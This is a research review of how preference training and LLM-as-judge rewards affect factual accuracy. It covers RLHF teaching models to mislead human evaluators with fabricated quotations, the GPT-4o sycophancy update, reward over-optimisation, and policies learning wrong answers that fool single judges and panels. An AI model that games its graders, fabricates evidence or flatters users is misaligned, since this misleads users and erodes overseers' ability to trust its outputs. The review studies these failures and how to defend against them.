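The effect of preference training on the accuracy of long answers depends on how one measures it. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) followed Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, through the usual training stages and scored it with FActScore, which splits an answer into single facts and reports the share that are correct. The base model, shown five examples, averaged 15.3 correct facts and 13.5 wrong ones per biography. After training to imitate 3,200 human-written answers, the model averaged 21.1 correct and 26.8 wrong. Most of the decline in the share of correct facts came at this stage, before any preference training.

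Lin and colleagues then applied DPO to pairs of answers that the model itself had ranked by how well they followed instructions, so the experiment tests the standard method more than it tests human raters.

| Questions | Right / wrong facts per answer before DPO | Right / wrong facts per answer after DPO | FActScore before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 44.7%, 42.3% |
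| Factual questions from AlpacaEval | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 38.6%, 41.6% |
| FAVA, a set of knowledge-intensive questions | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 54.4%, 52.9% |

The number of wrong facts per answer rose on all three sets, but the share of facts that were right fell only slightly on two and rose on the third. Much of the increase in errors came from longer answers, as biographies grew by 22% and the other answers by more than 60%. Biographies contained eight more errors on average, although any single sentence was nearly as reliable as before. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own version trained on proprietary data, did worse on biographies, averaging 43.6 wrong facts in each.

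When Lin and colleagues instead ranked answers by checking their facts against retrieved documents, DPO from the same starting model cut wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 23.9 and raised FActScore on all three sets. This comparison comes close to changing only the reward, although the factual pairs covered only questions that called for facts. The factuality-trained model was also less helpful, winning 41% of comparisons against the model trained on instruction-following.

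A smaller experiment in the same paper complicates the case against learned judges. Lin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs of biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which could read retrieved documents when writing the preferred biographies but not the rejected ones. The preferred biographies were 55% accurate and the rejected ones 39%, yet the trained model's biographies were only 23.5% accurate. When the unaided Llama-2 wrote both biographies in each pair and FActScore ranked them, accuracy after training reached 41.6%. Lin and colleagues think the first model learned to state kinds of facts it did not know. A better judge could hardly have prevented this, because the preferences already favoured the more accurate text.

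*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO often raised the hallucination rate of small open models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B and from 7.2% to 9.2% for Gemma-2-9B. A version of DPO that takes factuality into account lowered the rate for every model tested. For LLaMA-3-8B, it fell from 29.0% to 15.4%.

### Wrong answers that more people accept

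In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people found errors harder to spot, which none of the experiments above did. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's unit tests for that problem, 34 on average.

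Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, separately against two reward models. One was trained on judgements people made, without a time limit, of arguments about these passages, and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest unit tests. Passing those tests predicted human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdict predicts another's.

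They then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the arguments, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The people judging arguments could see the passage but had only 3 minutes per question, too little to read it all. Those judging programs had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

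| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, on items both models got wrong | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

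True accuracy barely rose in any of the three runs. After training against the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. In that run, approval rose by 6 points while the error rate rose by nearly 16. If accuracy was flat, evaluators must have accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones. They became worse at telling right from wrong, whereas the plausible explanations discussed earlier only made image judges more accepting.

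Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so lack of effort does not explain this.

The question-answering model fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF, but its fabrications were more convincing after. In one example, the earlier model defended a wrong answer with a vague general argument, while the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also contradicted itself less. In one programming example, a program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

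Wen and colleagues came closest to testing references directly in a further run that used true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the trained model misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Because little besides the reward changed, this is strong evidence for these tasks. It may not carry over to open questions, since every passage question had two options, one of them right, and didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. The programming run also shows how a fixed reference can fail. It used two unit tests rather than a learned judge, but they covered so little of the task that the policy could pass them with wrong programs.

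### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update, whose release finished on 25 April 2025, had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

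OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those users were much like the people whose ratings had helped train the model, so their approval was poor evidence that the ratings had done no harm.

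OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat behaviour such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch. Its explanation is an early assessment that includes no training runs isolating the effect of the new reward and no figures for factual accuracy. The explanation is better evidence that rewards based on user approval can favour agreement with users than that they increased fabrication.

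Some sycophancy is also older than preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions. They inserted claims such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how far each claim reduced the model's lead for its original answer:

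$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the model's original answer, $x$ is the claimed answer, and $p_0$ and $p_s$ are the model's probabilities without and with the claim. The answer changes to $x$ only if the push toward $x$ is at least as large as $\hat a$'s original lead over $x$. A tuned model may therefore change its answers less often because it starts out more certain, even if the claims influence it just as much.

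Every base model already deferred more to a professor than to a source described as unreliable, so preference training cannot be the only cause of that deference. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every tuned version dropped correct answers more often than its base did. Some of the tuned versions had only imitation training, so preference training cannot be the only cause of this behavior either.

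It can still amplify habits that are already there. The objective given earlier, which trades reward against drift, has an exact solution $\pi^*$, in which the odds between any two answers are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_2\mid x)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a judge gives 0.7 to "15 June" and 0.3 to "I don't know". Full optimisation multiplies the odds of the invented date by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.4, and by about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction specifically for agreement, which prevents it from rising during training while keeping the trained policy as close as possible to the usual result.

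### Raters, reward models and over-optimisation

Learning from human preferences can go wrong in three ways, each with its own remedy. First, raters may be unable to check a fact, such as someone's birthday. Second, raters may check carefully, but the reward model has only the text and their choices to learn from, so it learns that specific dates tend to win. Third, the reward model may rank ordinary replies well, but training pushes the policy towards unusual replies that the reward model scores wrongly, which is called over-optimisation.

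Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in a setting where raters could not be wrong. They took one large reward model as the "gold" standard, so that its preferences were correct by definition, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller proxy reward models to these labels and optimised a policy against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score followed

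$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b'd)$$

The first formula is for reinforcement learning and the second is for best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gain, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly exploitation reduces it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = a'/2b'$ for best-of-$n$. If the formulas hold far enough out, the gain from reinforcement learning falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and the gain from best-of-$n$ does so at 4 times.

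Simple random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals a normally distributed gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the expected gold score, but by less than the proxy score rises. A decline therefore suggests that the proxy has consistent errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

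Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. How the decline depends on the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for it.

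The gold score is a learned preference, so these experiments establish a mechanism but don't measure how many facts a policy invents. They also fit the human studies less well than one might expect. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, human approval rose after training, so the rewards were still a usable guide to what people would accept, but what people accepted had diverged from what was true. A larger reward model, more votes or earlier stopping would do little to fix that. The GPT-4o update looks similar, since users liked it. InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin is a more plausible example of a reward model extending a sensible preference too far.

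### Giving raters something to check

If the raters are the weak point, one option is to give them better information. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* with GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. GopherCite reads pages found by Google Search and answers with a quotation from one of them. The software can force the quotation to match the page word for word, which rules out invented quotations like those that persuaded the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

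Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose which of two answers they preferred. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 such comparisons, then used it to train the policy and to pick the best of several answers. Like the raters, the reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

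| Method | Supported and plausible, short factual questions | Supported and plausible, questions needing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation training, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation training, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanation) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised the first-answer figures by about 10 points on both question sets, with the same documents available before and after. The sets had 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are about 7 points either way and the size of the gain is uncertain. Picking the best of many answers helped more, and brought the short answers close to the 83.5% that raters gave to human-written answers with their evidence.

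The reward model also helped decide when not to answer. GopherCite's training taught it to answer every question, but Menick and colleagues could replace any answer that scored below a chosen threshold with "I don't know". Declining about 30% of questions this way raised the share of attempted questions with supported and plausible answers to over 90% for the short questions and over 80% for the others. A learned judge that sees evidence can therefore help reduce unsupported answers, even when the policy has not learned to abstain.

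But an answer can be supported by a source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative, barely above the original model's 21.2% without search. GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than the original model's (22.4% against 31.0%), though they were informative more often (96.9% against 82.2%). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The true answer would have been harder to support, because few pages state that the drink does not make people grow wings.

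## What happens when a model is trained against a judge with no reference

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many developers use a language model as the grader, sometimes the same model they are training. If a model recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them, it could improve without any labelled data. Wen and colleagues found that training for people's approval can raise approval without improving accuracy. Zhou tested whether the same happens with an LLM judge that has no reference answer, and ran a control that changed only the source of the labels.

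### A model that grades its own answers

The main experiment uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. One round of training has four steps.

1. The model answers each of 128 training problems four times.
2. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, reads each problem and answer without the known solution and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
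3. For each problem where the verdicts differ, a program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the accepted answer.

Zhou ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, and each run had two rounds. A hidden check compared final answers on 1,319 test problems with the known solutions, but neither the judge nor the training used its results. Zhou made the policy reply in a short fixed format without reasoning first. Qwen3 models get most of these problems right when they can reason, but Qwen3-4B got only 21% right in this format, which left the judge many wrong answers to catch.

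The judge caught fewer of the model's wrong answers as training went on. It accepted 71.6% of the test answers before training and 93.8% after, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer version with five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not change.

The policy and the judge are the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the judge as it was before training and had it grade wrong answers from before and after. On a subset of 128 problems, its false-positive rate rose from 65% on the earlier answers to 89% on the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were neatly laid out but had incorrect arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so length does not explain the increase.

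### Where the extra approvals come from

A judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, combines its verdicts on right and wrong answers. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the true-positive rate (the share of right answers that the judge accepts) and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then the pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's success:

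$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers it rejects. The gap reaches its limit of $1-a$ when the judge accepts everything.

In the first of the three runs, accuracy after training was about 0.20, the true-positive rate was 0.965 and the false-positive rate was 0.906, which gives

$$p = 0.20 \times 0.965 + 0.80 \times 0.906 = 0.193 + 0.725 = 0.918$$

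The judge therefore overstated accuracy by 0.718, when the maximum possible was 0.80. The average pass rate across all three runs was higher, at 0.938. Before training, the judge's true-positive rate was 0.964 and its false-positive rate was 0.651. It approved right answers at the same rate throughout training, so essentially all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

Zhou calls the limit on the gap a falsifiable bound, which seems too generous. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed $1-a$ whatever the judge does. An experiment can still show how close training brings the gap to that limit.

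| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

When a policy is usually right, the judge has few wrong answers to accept by mistake. The risk is greatest when the policy makes many errors and the judge accepts many of them at the start of training. Zhou found that the product of the policy's starting error rate and the judge's starting false-positive rate ranked the settings by how badly training went wrong.

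### The same loop with an answer key

The control labels the pairs by exact match to the known answers. In this comparison, training on the judge's labels raised the pass rate by 14 points without improving accuracy. Training on exact-match labels moved the gap by less than 1 point and raised accuracy by 3 points. So rewarding the judge's approval, rather than DPO itself, makes errors more convincing.

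This is good evidence for two steps of the argument for references, that training exploits a judge's tendency to accept plausible answers and that a fixed reference does not reward plausibility. It is much weaker evidence that a reference removes errors. After training on the answer key, the policy still got most problems wrong, and the judge would have accepted those wrong answers about as readily as before. If invented birthdays responded to training as wrong sums did, using an answer key on this small scale would keep fabrications from becoming more persuasive but would not make them much rarer.

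Whether inflation occurs also depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed flat, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose, so a developer who tried such a loop once and saw no inflation could conclude little from it. Gemma's answers got longer in the three inflated runs, unlike Qwen's, so the two models may have learned different ways to get wrong answers past the judge.

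### Stronger judges and panels of judges

One possible remedy is a better judge, or several judges from different companies. Zhou had other models grade the first run's answers but did not use their grades in training.

| Judge | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
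| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy learned to convince one judge, and its answers also convinced the others. Llama's rate rose least, but it also rejected more right answers than before, and ended only 8 points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

The panel requires unanimity and still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same thing, the plausibility of an answer, and none becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the three judges' separate false-positive rates, it follows that

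$$f_{\text{panel}} \ge f_1\, f_2\, f_3$$

The right side is what the panel's rate would be if the judges erred independently. Here the left side was 55% and the right side was 47%. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, which makes all the judges more likely to accept them at the same time. Changing the voting rule does not help if, under the new rule, an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The argument assumes that the judges have only plausibility to go on, so it would fail if even one judge reliably rejected the plausible errors.

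Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel really has, on tasks where judges decide whether one statement follows from another. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel carries the information of

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. On two of the three main datasets the best single judge beat the panel by several points, and on the third they were level. No training was involved, so these judges shared their mistakes before any policy went looking for them. By the same formula, Zhou's three judges, whose acceptances of wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, amount to between 1.7 and 1.9 votes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026),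 which deals with open-ended questions, likewise points out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges make.

Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found something similar on open-ended tasks. Policies easily gamed judges that did not reason, and policies trained with reasoning judges gave answers that also deceived stronger judges.

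### A judge that has to answer first

So far the evidence favours references. The next result complicates that, because it fixes the judge without giving it one.

Zhou's ordinary judge already had an instruction to solve the problem independently. Given a firmer instruction to work out the answer before scoring and to reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer throughout. On the same 128 problems, the false-positive rate dropped to 1.2%. A Llama-3.1-8B judge under the same rule accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

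In the strictest version the judge never sees the policy's answer at all. Suppose it solves a share $s$ of the problems on which the policy is wrong. It can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$f \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, which puts the limit at 7%. The measured rate was about 1%, because two wrong answers to a sum usually differ. The judge also accepted 97% of right answers. The 71.9% rate under the firmer instruction is far above what a judge of this ability could reach by working independently, so that instruction cannot have made it do so. The judge could catch these errors, but seeing a proposed answer first kept it from catching them.

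Part of the gain may come from giving the judge more room to reason. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its verdict and had to give the score before the explanation. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved each problem without seeing the response could reason for 2,048 tokens. This explanation may not apply to the test on the 128 problems, where Zhou presents the commitment as the only difference between the two prompts. A test with equal token limits would show how much the extra room contributed to the other results.

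The method also works as a training reward. Zhou reran the loop with the judge that solves each problem before seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. With a Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, the rate stayed at about 0.5% in all three runs. Accuracy did not improve in either case. A fixed reference is therefore not the only protection against increasingly convincing errors. The standard of comparison has to be independent of the answer under review, as an answer key always is. A judge's own solution is independent only if the judge commits to it before seeing that answer.

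The solution a judge commits to first also has to be right. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge pick from 16 programs, then checking its verdicts on its picks against hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution first, the gap between its approval rate and the programs' actual success rate fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

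Gozel (2026) found the same limit with much stronger models in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in batches of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs seeded the next batch. Half the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, prompted through a widely used grading tool. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

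| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge praised the line that contained the bug because its reasoning contained the same mistake. On the second, the solution the judge had committed to was wrong. In one run, the programs settled at exactly that solution's level of correctness while the score was 0.99.

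Two other tasks showed no gap under either judge, so the contrast rests on two small problems. Even the clean result may be partly luck. In separate attempts, Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once in three tries, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it every time and was hardly fooled as an ordinary judge. The judge's ability to solve the task mattered more than its size, and a developer can easily check that ability beforehand. Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found none that has the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already visible, much like the instruction that failed for Zhou.

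### From wrong sums to invented facts

Zhou's policies got sums wrong rather than inventing quotations or birthdays. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check a sum from the question alone, which isn't true of a quotation or a birthday. On TruthfulQA, the only test with factual questions, the judge's scores were not inflated, and after training they slightly understated the policy's truthfulness. But the policy was already 89% truthful before training, so the judge had little room to overstate it. The result is therefore almost no evidence about questions on which a model is mostly ignorant.

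In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave two models 500 factual questions from HaluEval QA, each with one right answer. Without supporting material, Llama-3.1-8B got 32% right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 45%. A judge that accepted every answer would overstate their accuracy by 68 and 55 percentage points.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first would probably help less there. In Zhou's experiment, the same model scored 20% as the policy and 93% as the judge, because the experiment suppressed the policy's reasoning but not the judge's. Reasoning helps much less with a birthday, which a model either remembers or does not. If a judge knows 5% of the birthdays in a training set, its false-positive rate is only guaranteed to stay below about 95%, which is practically no protection. In practice, it would reject most dates, true or invented, because its own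 guess would seldom match. But a judge built from the same model would tend to confirm errors that the model makes consistently, like the near-certain ones that mostly came back unchanged when Huang and colleagues sampled again. Those are also the fabrications that a user is least likely to question.

A judge's unreliable memory can also make it reject true answers. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the HaluEval question and answer but no source, it flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong. It flagged 20% when shown only the answer and 15% when given the source material. They suspect that the question prompted the judge to recall its own answer and use it as a reference, although the two prompts without the source also differed in wording. Giving the judge the known answer worked best.

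They then let models revise their answers using the judge's reports. Before revision, 77% of 300 answers were right. This fell to 73% with feedback from a judge without the source and to 74% with a bare instruction to revise, so the reports did no measurable harm beyond that of revising. With feedback from a judge that had the source, 78% were right. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, accuracy fell 7 points without the source and rose 16 points with it. The experiment tested revision rather than training, but it used factual questions instead of arithmetic, and feedback helped only when the judge could see the source.

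Other work suggests that a judge without references can make a model more truthful. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* tested a version of DPO that took its factuality labels from GPT-4o-mini, which had no reference answers. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with noticeable errors fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. GPT-4o-mini also graded these answers, so this drop alone doesn't show whether they became more accurate or just more convincing. But Qwen2.5-14B also improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have a fixed answer key.

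That gain is hard to dismiss, and two features of the training may explain it. Some of the false answers came from a language model instructed to insert false claims into correct answers, so spotting them did not depend entirely on the judge's knowledge. The labels were also fixed before training, whereas Zhou's judge graded new answers in each round, which gave the policy another chance to exploit it. A learned judge may be safer when it labels answers once before training than when it grades new ones throughout.

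A model can also check facts against its own memory. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, fine-tuned models to follow an answer with a probing question, check whether the two replies agree, and then answer or abstain. Factual hallucination rates fell by 9.7% to 53.3%, with a small loss of recall. The models learned by imitating worked examples, so they had no judge's reward to exploit, but the result suggests that disagreement between a model's own replies is some evidence of what it does not know.

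Rewards based on such agreement are less dependable. In a majority-vote reward, the policy answers a question many times, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this with small models. On science questions, the reward rose sharply and then performance deteriorated. Only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable, and only on mathematics questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that such votes can still push training in the same direction as verified answers, because the effect depends on whether their errors add up across a batch, but it describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

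The closest evidence on invented specifics comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which tested open models before and after post-training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model based only on surface features of citations, not on whether the cited works existed, ranked the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

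We would expect this if training had rewarded the look of scholarship. However, Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. Post-trained models also follow instructions better, and a model that supplies sources whenever someone asks for them will invent some. As Naboulsi says, settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, like Zhou's experiment on arithmetic.

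The exact-match half of such an experiment might give less clear results for facts. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) rewarded models for correct final answers to knowledge questions and tracked the false statements in the reasoning that led to them. The reward depended only on the final answer but reinforced the reasoning as well. In multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of those false statements rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for similar statements that had received no reward. Comparing answers with evidence doesn't guarantee more factual models either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods of training for factuality, and none significantly beat the untrained model overall. A reward for supported claims led one policy to pad its biographies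 with claims that were supported but irrelevant.

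## Rewards that check answers against documents

The way a reward uses evidence partly determines whether a policy pads its answers. A verifier with documents can score an answer by the share of its claims that the documents support, or only by whether the documents contradict it anywhere. Chen and colleagues trained the same two models on each of these rewards, and also on the ratings of an LLM judge that had no documents. Their experiment is the most direct comparison so far between a learned judge and a document check on invented facts.

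### The all-or-nothing check

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4.1 selected the requests that call for checkable facts. Chen and colleagues searched Google for each prompt beforehand and stored up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three reliable ones. Only the verifier sees these pages, so the policy must answer from memory and cannot avoid errors by copying from them.

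The policy generates eight answers to each prompt. Each answer gets 1 if the verifier, Qwen3-32B, finds no contradiction with the eight retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. The verifier is instructed to count a wrong date, name, cause or attribution as an error, but not an omission or a claim that the passages do not mention, such as an invented prize.

The other document-based reward is VeriScore, which was designed to evaluate long answers. It splits an answer into single claims, retrieves passages for each claim, and returns the share of claims that the passages support. The invented prize therefore lowers the score even if no passage mentions it. The LLM judge rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10.

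In the table below, the error rate for long answers is the share of claims that are wrong, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. For short answers, it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The last column gives Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 judges how helpful answers are.

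| Training | 8B, long answers | 8B, short answers | 4B, long answers | 4B, short answers | 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3 as released) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% | 54.7% |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% | 42.2% |
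| GRPO, all-or-nothing check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 53.9% |

The all-or-nothing check cut Qwen3-8B's error rate by 39% on long answers and 54% on short ones. Training on the quality judge raised the rate on long answers by 3.5 percentage points and lowered it on short answers by 2.2. Changes that small could be noise, so it is safer to conclude that rewarding judged quality had no effect on accuracy than that it did harm. It also had almost no effect on the AlpacaEval score. The policy seems to have exploited this judge much less than Zhou's policies exploited theirs.

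Most of the improvement came from Qwen3-8B making fewer claims. After training with the all-or-nothing check, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of wrong claims per biography therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, and its right answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, it declined 27.5% of the questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28%, and right answers fell from about 49% to 44%. When Chen and colleagues made the models answer every question, accuracy on both tests was practically the same before and after training. Training had taught the model, imperfectly, which of its claims to withhold, while leaving its knowledge of the facts unchanged.

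The two document-based rewards were closer on some tests than on average. On obscure subjects, Qwen3-8B's error rate was 29.5% after training with VeriScore and 29.2% after training with the all-or-nothing check. Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to keep the model's other abilities from degrading, so some of VeriScore's disadvantage on accuracy may come from less training.

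### How much of the gain comes from the documents

The all-or-nothing check differs from the quality judge in three ways: it compares answers with documents, tests for factual errors rather than quality, and gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating. Any of these differences could have produced part of the gain.

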